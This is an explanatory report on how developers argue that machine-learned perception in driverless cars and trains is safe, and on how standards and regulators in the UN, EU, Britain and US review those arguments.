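*Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) summarises a later version of the method. Waymo defines hazards and acceptance criteria in each layer and chooses indicators to connect them. Reviewers then assess the credibility of the case by working down from the main claim to check whether the arguments and acceptance criteria are reasonable, and up from the evidence to check whether the tests were sound and represent the conditions in which the cars will drive. The assessment also covers how the company carries out the process.

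Before deployment, Waymo treats its figures for the acceptance criteria as predictions. After deployment, it compares them with results on the road and revises the safety case where necessary. This is sensible given the limits of testing.

Outsiders cannot check Waymo's predictions because the company has not published the full case. For closed freeway lanes, a reviewer would want to know whether the hazard analysis included a gap between cones, what rate of misreading Waymo accepted, and how many closures it tested. The reviewer would also need the rate Waymo predicted after its June 2026 software update to tell whether the 11 entries that autumn were within the prediction or far above it.

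Waymo's decision to deploy also includes what it calls "careful safety and engineering judgment". Some judgment is unavoidable, since no formula can determine whether a simulation is realistic enough. But an outsider who sees only the decision cannot tell good judgment from excessive optimism. Waymo could publish its main claims, limits and predicted rates without releasing its software, which would make its record much easier to assess.

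Tesla has disclosed less about its argument. According to Ullrich and colleagues, it collects difficult cases from customers' cars, uses them to retrain its networks, and runs new versions in the background before letting them drive. It uses more than 200 triggers to detect errors such as inconsistent estimates of another vehicle's position or speed. This can find errors effectively, but they note that, beyond this, Tesla doesn't explain how it argues that a new version is safe to use.

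### Trains that may miss one obstacle in 100

A driverless train's software has to recognise people and objects ahead. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) reviews how developers might argue that it does so safely.

One German project, safe.trAIn, considers a 1 per cent probability of failure on demand appropriate, meaning that the system may fail at one obstacle in 100. Whether this is strict enough depends on how often obstacles appear. Suppose that the function had to meet the less strict EU rail target of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, and that nothing else would prevent an accident. The highest acceptable rate of obstacles would be

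10⁻⁷ / 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per hour

or one in 100,000 hours of operation. On a line where people step onto the track more often, the perception system would have to do better or another safeguard would have to help. Thomas and Conrad say that the use of data on obstacle frequency is still under discussion.

Thomas and Conrad are also cautious about using human train drivers as the benchmark. Simply assuming one human error per 1,000 hours leads to comparatively strict requirements, but a recent study found that even in good visibility, drivers could avoid only 30 per cent of collisions with obstacles. They suggest that this finding might justify much lower requirements. That would be reasonable for obstacles that appear too late for any train to stop, but a system with better sensors should not get the same allowance for obstacles it could detect earlier than a person.

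Under conventional software standards, developers trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and show that tests have exercised the code. Neither works well for a neural network. No readable line of code corresponds to "recognise a person on the track", and a single random image can exercise most of the network's code because the same calculations run for almost every input.

Thomas and Conrad's partial solution is to divide the operational design domain into many "micro" domains, each with its own requirement, training examples and tests. One might be a person beside a curved track in rain at dusk. This makes gaps in the data easier to see, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Five conditions with four settings each produce 1,024 micro domains. By the rule of three, showing a miss rate below 1 per cent would take about 300 trials without a miss in each micro domain, or more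 than 300,000 in total. A hazard left out of the conditions would still have no micro domain.

They expect such measures to justify only a low level of safety integrity for the network itself. The surrounding design has to provide the rest, including through conventional checkers, different networks working in parallel, and comparisons with maps. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* similarly warns that conventional components may have to compensate for weak learned ones, and so may need more complex requirements than usual. The argument then depends on how independent the checkers are.

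### When one network does everything

SMIRK's detector outputs boxes that a tester can compare with the true positions of pedestrians. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), a worked example from Britain's standards body, is also about an object detector. An end-to-end driving system, in which one network turns sensor data into steering and speed, may not output such boxes.

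In the cone example, claim 2 was that perception marks a closed lane in time, and claim 3 was that the planner then stays out of it. If the network never marks lanes, a developer cannot test either claim and has to combine them into a single claim that the car does not enter closed lanes.

That claim is closer to what matters for safety, and testing it doesn't require deciding which perception errors are dangerous. But the testing misses some useful evidence. Suppose the car treats a closed lane as open but stays out because it is following a truck that has moved over. The car passes the test, although it would have entered the lane if the truck had not been there. A tester who could inspect the perception output would have found the error.

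End-to-end systems are also harder to test. A developer can replay a recording to a separate perception system and check its output. Replaying the same recording to an end-to-end system reliably shows only its first response, because a different steering command would have changed every later image. The developer needs a simulator to generate those images realistically. If the limit is one misreading in 60,000 closures, showing that the system meets it takes about 180,000 simulated closures without a misreading.

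One remedy is to train the driving network to also report objects and lane closures. These reports help engineers investigate mistakes, but the network could report a closure correctly and still choose its path from other features of the image. To test for this, engineers can remove the cones that mark a closure from an image and check whether the report and the path both change. A separate checker with its own perception offers stronger protection, at least against the hazards it can recognise.

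Vision-language-action models, which accept spoken or written instructions as well as images, add another source of error. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) propose two reusable argument patterns, one to support the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one to support the claim that it accepts suitable ones. They apply both to SimLingo, a camera-based research model that drives in a simulator, and break the claims down by situation, such as changing lanes, overtaking or reversing.

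Both claims depend on how the model interprets the scene. If a passenger asks the car to move into the right-hand lane and the model mistakes a closed lane for an open one, it will treat the instruction as safe. The patterns from Yu and colleagues address a real new hazard, but they cover the older problem of perception only with a broad goal that SimLingo processes camera information properly. A developer would have to divide that goal into many claims about missed objects, wrong positions and misread contexts before the argument about instructions could support putting a car on the road.

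### Looking for reasons to doubt the case

A team that writes a safety case starts with the conclusion that the system is safe and then collects support for it. This invites confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence that agrees with what one already believes. For example, the team may accept a good result without question but investigate a bad one until it finds an innocent explanation.

One countermeasure is to record what safety engineers call defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or why its evidence might not support it. For SMIRK, one could have read: "The check may reject people whose clothes were missing from the training data." The team would then have had to calculate the miss rate for each figure separately, and the claim would have remained open until they dealt with the result. Yu and colleagues mention research that uses language models to generate defeaters.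 This could produce more objections than a tired review team would, but many trivial ones could distract reviewers from the few that matter.

Independent reviewers are more likely to raise awkward objections. Borg and colleagues gave the final model tests to engineers from a company that had not developed the model. They also held formal inspections of the system and data requirements, in which reviewers looked for problems separately before meeting to compare them. The overlap between the reviewers' findings can indicate how many problems remain. If one reviewer finds 20 problems, another finds 15, and 10 are the same, the estimated total is

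20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the two reviewers have found 25 problems, so about five remain. But if they have the same training and overlook the same kinds of problem, their findings will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. SMIRK's reviewers all came from organisations in the project. They did not catch the two different limits for sequences of misses, so a formal process with separate testers does not guarantee that somebody will notice a contradiction.

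Liability can also discourage openness. Borg and colleagues report that their industrial partners were very reluctant to be associated with anything that might imply responsibility, even for software meant only for a simulator. A company with cars on public roads has much more to lose, which helps explain why outsiders see so few complete safety cases.

A safety case can also leave its own uncertainty unstated. Suppose a case depends on five claims and a reviewer is 95 per cent confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all five are true is

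0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

Even a small doubt about the argument can matter more than the failure rate it supports. If the argument is sound, suppose the car misses one object in 10 million encounters. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the argument is wrong and the car actually misses one in 1,000, the expected miss rate is about

0.05 × 0.001 = 5 × 10⁻⁵

or one in 20,000, which is 500 times the stated rate.

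The 5 per cent is a judgment, and two reviewers could reasonably choose very different figures. Thomas and Conrad still recommend managing such uncertainties explicitly, partly because they can guide development. If most of the doubt is about whether the test closures resemble real ones, the developer should collect more varied closures before paying for another sensor.

### When the road contradicts a claim

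Some assumptions in a safety case become false after the developer writes them down. The fleet may move to a city where road crews use different cones, or a software update may change how the cars classify a stopped bus. A safety case therefore needs field indicators, which are measurements taken during operation to check whether a claim still holds. Each indicator needs a threshold at which the developer reopens the claim.

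Suppose claim 2 allows one misreading in 10,000 closures and a large fleet meets 20,000 closures a month. If the claim is true, the fleet should average no more than two misreadings a month. The operator might reopen the claim after seven in one month. A fleet exactly at the limit would reach seven by chance in about one month out of 220, while a fleet with five times the permitted rate would do so in about 87 per cent of months.

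The indicator works only if somebody notices the misreadings. If the operator detected only one in five, the second fleet would appear to misread two closures a month, which is exactly the limit. Waymo's field safety process collects concerns from employees, riders, the public and suppliers. People can report only the errors they are there to see, so the operator also needs a systematic check against lists of closed lanes.

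The developer should decide in advance what happens if the threshold is crossed, such as keeping the fleet off freeways until new evidence supports the claim. Otherwise a team under pressure can explain each event as unusual and leave the claim unchanged. Waymo attributed its autumn lane entries to unusual circumstances, which may be correct. But a claim about rare misreadings is largely a claim about unusual circumstances, so a series of such events is evidence against it.

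## What do standards and regulators accept as proof?

Few outsiders see a complete safety case, but in some countries a public authority must examine one before driverless cars can go into service. Engineering standards influence what developers put in a safety case. The law determines who, if anyone, reviews it and what happens when the cars' performance later contradicts it.

### What the standards cover

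The main standards describe the work a developer should do and record. None of them sets a maximum rate for misread scenes, and they are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

| Standard | What it requires on perception | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) | Control of malfunctions, such as a failed camera or corrupted memory | Misreadings that happen when nothing has broken |
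| ISO 21448 (2022) | A search for functional insufficiencies and the conditions that expose them | The acceptance criterion, and how much searching is enough |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety requirements, suitable data and a safety argument for components that use AI | Which metrics to use and what error rate to accept |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Design, verification and validation of the whole automated driving system | The numerical limits for a particular car |
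| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | A safety case that covers a long list of topics, including perception and machine learning | The design, the test methods and the pass mark |

ISO 26262 also requires a safety case, but that safety case can be complete without mentioning a closed lane. Reviewers should therefore check which hazards a developer's safety case covers.

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the two older ISO standards to trained components. It requires developers to specify and check training and test data, much as they would a physical part. UL 4600 lists prompts, which are topics for the safety case to address. Developers must respond to the mandatory prompts and can skip some of the others if they give a reason. The prompts help a team remember awkward subjects, but an assessor still has to judge whether the answers are adequate.

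### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 comes closest to addressing misread scenes. Its central idea is the triggering condition, a feature of a situation that causes the system to react hazardously. For the car described earlier, whose training data included very few night-time closures, darkness is the triggering condition.

The standard divides scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the system handles them safely. For closed lanes, the four areas might contain these cases:

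| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Upright cones in daylight, which the car reads correctly in tests | Cones in front of a low sun, which the car has misread in tests |
| Unknown | Cones of an untested colour, which the car would read correctly | A gap left by fallen cones, which nobody has tested and the car would misread |

Developers shrink the known unsafe area by improving the design or narrowing the operational design domain. They shrink the unknown unsafe area by looking for new triggering conditions through analysis, simulation and road driving. They must then show that the remaining risk meets the acceptance criterion.

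The last step is difficult because nobody can count unknown scenarios directly. One option is the Good–Turing estimate, which statisticians use to predict how often something new will turn up:

chance that the next case is a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total cases

If a fleet passes 30,000 closures and 12 kinds of misreading each occur exactly once, the chance of a new kind at the next closure is about 12 in 30,000, or one in 2,500. That is 24 times the limit of one misreading in 60,000 closures derived earlier from the harm equation. The estimate requires someone to detect the misreadings and sort them into kinds, and it assumes that future closures resemble past ones. It is still a better basis for deciding when to stop searching than the engineers' inability to think of more kinds.

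Trained networks make triggering conditions harder to list in advance. An engineer can predict that glare will cause problems for a camera, but probably would not have predicted that yellow clothing would affect the early system Koopman describes.

### The legal regimes compared

Governments differ most in whether anyone outside the company reviews the argument before deployment. The table shows the position in December 2026.

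| Regime | Safety case required first? | Reviewer | Numerical target | If events on the road contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN regulation, expected in force in January 2027 | Yes | National authority | None | The manufacturer must investigate, report and revise its analysis |
| EU type approval | Yes, in the form of a documented "safety concept" | National authority or a technical service acting for it | Indicative only | The authority can withdraw a certificate, and possibly the approval |
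| Britain, full framework expected in late 2027 | Yes, through the UN regulation | Approval authority, then the Secretary of State for Transport | None | The government can impose sanctions |
| US federal law | No | Nobody before deployment | None | The manufacturer recalls the cars, and NHTSA can investigate |
| California | Not under its 2018 deployment rules | Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | None | The DMV can restrict or suspend the permit |

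### The UN regulation

A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules exist in two legal forms. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement, under which a car approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement whose members, including the United States, Canada and China, each decide how much of the regulation to adopt. An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027.

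*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, calls the safety case the "center of gravity" of the draft. The manufacturer has to argue that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Authorities assess the evidence, including the simulations, and may demand audits, demonstrations or more tests.

The draft requires the system to "detect and respond to objects and events relevant to" the driving task, which would include a row of cones. It sets no limit on how often the system may fail to do so. Under another clause, the system's driving must not cause a collision, but a car that drives through an empty closed lane doesn't breach that clause.

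Officials are still working out how to assess some of the requirements. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises papers that governments submitted in autumn 2026. According to a British paper, some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching provision for assessing them, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. Japan proposed a review of end-to-end systems because outsiders can see little of how these systems reach decisions, which makes it hard to find the cause of an accident.

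The European Commission presented research on safety performance indicators, measurements that might warn of danger before anyone is hurt. The research used a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both are useful warnings of an ordinary crash, but neither would reveal a misread lane closure if the lane was empty, because there would be nothing nearby to measure.

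China helped lead the drafting of the global rules for automated driving. Its industry ministry said in June that it was preparing mandatory national standards with more detailed technical requirements than the global rules, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). In that statement, the ministry did not say whether the standards would limit perception errors.

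### Type approval in the European Union

The EU already has binding rules. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* requires a manufacturer to submit its safety concept to a national authority, with a statement that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The authority then uses "targeted spot checks and tests" to verify the argument and confirm that the manufacturer did what it described.

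Several of the regulation's provisions apply directly to misread scenes. The manufacturer must analyse situations in which "lack of or wrong comprehension of the vehicle environment" could create an unreasonable risk. The car must interact safely with police officers and road maintenance workers. The regulation also suggests an overall limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, though manufacturers can justify another measure.

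The most valuable provision requires the manufacturer to show that the system does not increase risk compared with human driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The hypothetical fleet that was almost 20 times safer than people overall but 20 times worse at badly marked closures would pass the first test and fail the second. The second test can catch much of what an overall average misses, but it would catch this problem only if someone had listed badly marked closures as a scenario and knew how well people handle them.

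Physical tests can check only a small part of the argument. Suppose a car misreads one closure in 1,000, which is 60 times the limit of one in 60,000, and the authority tests it at 50 closures. The chance of seeing even one misreading is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5 per cent

The authority therefore has to rely mainly on the manufacturer's evidence and on its own ability to find weaknesses in it. The regulation requires assessors to be competent in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It has no similar requirement for machine learning, and an amendment in March 2026 did not add one.

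After approval, manufacturers must report critical occurrences without delay. These are collisions that trigger an airbag, cause damage above a threshold or injure someone badly enough to need medical assistance. Entering an empty closed lane isn't critical, but if the manufacturer notices it, it could be reported as a non-critical occurrence, a category that includes anything relevant to the system's safety on the road.

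The car's mandatory data recorder may not capture a severe perception error. It must log events such as collisions, emergency manoeuvres, system failures and requests for remote help. It must record a lane change only if an emergency manoeuvre, a collision or a similar event follows within 30 seconds. If a car classified a closed lane as open with high confidence and moved into it without encountering anyone, the required data could therefore contain no record of the error.

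Each manufacturer needs a certificate for its safety management system, the processes by which it manages safety from design to retirement. The certificate lasts up to three years, and the authority must withdraw it if the manufacturer does not immediately address major failings that the authority finds. The vehicle can then lose its approval.

The EU has also limited the number of cars that any mistake could affect. Its scheme for driverless vehicles allows up to 1,500 registrations of each type a year. The March amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), made unlimited numbers possible only for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 kilometres an hour.

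The perception tests for parking are also more concrete. Testers place the "smallest relevant object" in the car's path in up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp, and the car must stop. The authority sets the pass and fail criteria, but the manufacturer specifies the object, which the amendment defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. An authority would need to question that choice, because a test with a standing child does not show that the car will stop for one lying down.

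### Britain's driving test for software

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, after a vehicle receives type approval, the Secretary of State for Transport must also decide whether it can drive itself "safely and legally", guided by a statement of safety principles. The Department for Transport published a draft of that statement for consultation in June, in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) reports that the final version will go to Parliament in 2027.

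The law requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The draft describes that standard in ten principles about how vehicles should behave. Cars should obey temporary restrictions such as roadworks, respond safely to instructions from emergency services and avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. The last of these could protect road workers from a system that improves average safety but puts them at greater risk.

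The Department for Transport considered a numerical target and rejected it for now. Small trials in Britain will not produce enough data to show whether a fleet meets one, and crash figures would be available only after the decision to authorise. These are sound reasons not to demand statistical proof of a low death rate before authorisation, but weaker reasons to avoid numerical targets altogether, since a developer could test a limit on how often the system misreads road closures with far fewer miles than a death rate requires.

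British officials have adapted the framework that driving examiners use for people. A behavioural test is easy to understand and can include situations that crash statistics miss. However, examiners would need to vary the cones, lighting and traffic much more than for a human learner. They can reasonably expect a person who handles three road closures correctly to understand a fourth, but a network may have learned a feature that those three happened to share.

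In Britain, the Secretary of State must publish an annual report on the performance of authorised vehicles. The monitoring system is unfinished, so the report could still be made to cover dangerous perception errors as well as collisions.

### Self-certification and recalls in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Sidley explains that federal safety standards must be specific and objective, and that no federal regulation yet covers automated driving systems as a whole. A manufacturer can therefore truthfully certify that its car meets every applicable standard without providing any evidence that the car recognises a closed lane.

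Federal regulators act mainly after deployment, through incident reports, investigations and recalls. When a manufacturer decides that a vehicle has a safety defect, it must notify NHTSA within five working days and offer a free remedy. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall. A defect must create an unreasonable risk, but it need not have injured anyone, so Waymo could recall its cars over closed lanes even though there had been no collision.

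This approach produces much stronger evidence than a test before approval. A car that misreads one closure in 1,000 would probably get through 50 test closures without misreading any, but a fleet of such cars that passes 20,000 closures a month would misread about 20 in its first month. However, road workers bear the risk while the evidence accumulates.

A recall also does not have to include a new safety case. The notice describes the defect and the remedy, which may be a software update that the company has already installed. NHTSA does not normally approve the remedy beforehand or require the company to predict how often the error will recur.

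The federal government may move closer to safety cases, but only through voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA asked in July 2026 for comments on new guidance for automated driving, which may include chapters on safety cases and work zones. The comment period runs until July 2027. NHTSA also wants to extend its incident reporting rules by three years and simplify them to focus on safety-critical information.

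Adoption of the UN rules doesn't automatically change US law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to begin its own process for incorporating them, and must give a reason if it decides it cannot. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not write the text into its regulations.

States have filled part of the gap. Under California's 2018 rules, a company applying to deploy driverless cars certifies that its own tests have convinced it the cars are safe. The California Public Utilities Commission separately permits companies to carry paying passengers. These permits let the state act quickly. The DMV did not have to establish a defect under federal law before barring Waymo from freeways, and it did so eight days before the company filed its recall.

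The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill before Congress since February 2026, could change this balance. It would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and aims to replace state-by-state rules with a federal framework, which would spare companies from meeting many sets of rules. But if the law removed California's power to restrict permits without giving NHTSA a way to act as quickly, vehicles could keep making dangerous perception errors for longer.

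### Learned perception in aircraft and trains

Aviation authorities require approval before use and are introducing machine learning cautiously. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight, but not those that act without it. Applicants have to define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that the data represent those conditions, and provide evidence that the model will perform well on new inputs. If a learned system wrongly identifies a runway, an airline pilot can disregard it, provided there is time to notice the error. A driverless car has nobody on board to do this, so approval of a pilot's aid would only weakly support approving a robotaxi.

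European rail law divides responsibility more explicitly. For a significant change, the company proposing it analyses the hazards and an independent body assesses the analysis. The company then signs a declaration that it has controlled every identified hazard to an acceptable level. This process can cover a learned obstacle detector, but the declaration doesn't cover a misreading that nobody identified. If Thomas and Conrad are right that such a detector can justify only a low level of integrity by itself, the assessor would also have to examine the surrounding safeguards.

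### Is "certify" the right word?

None of the authorities described here certifies that a misclassification will not cause harm. The word "certify" is accurate for some of the documents, but misleading for what authorities conclude about perception.

In the EU, the strongest statement is the manufacturer's signed declaration that the system is free from unreasonable risk. This means only that the overall risk is no higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable conditions. The manufacturer also attests that it has the required safety processes and will maintain them. Once the authority has certified those processes and approved the vehicle type, the remaining risk is "deemed to be acceptable" for entry into service, but the manufacturer stays responsible for safety throughout the system's life.

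In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles comply with standards that do not cover the driving software's decisions. In Britain, the Secretary of State will authorise a vehicle after deciding that it passes the self-driving test. "Authorise" and "approve" are more accurate words than "prove" here, because a regulator permits a vehicle's use based on evidence and does not guarantee that it will handle each scene correctly.

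Software updates make the difference more important, because an authority can examine only a particular version. The Netherlands has proposed to the UN group that authorities regulate AI through a company's management processes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that this would avoid having to reapprove the model after each update, so companies could install urgent fixes quickly. But the authority could certify a careful process without knowing whether the current model recognises a closed lane, unless the company also had to repeat its perception tests and report the results.
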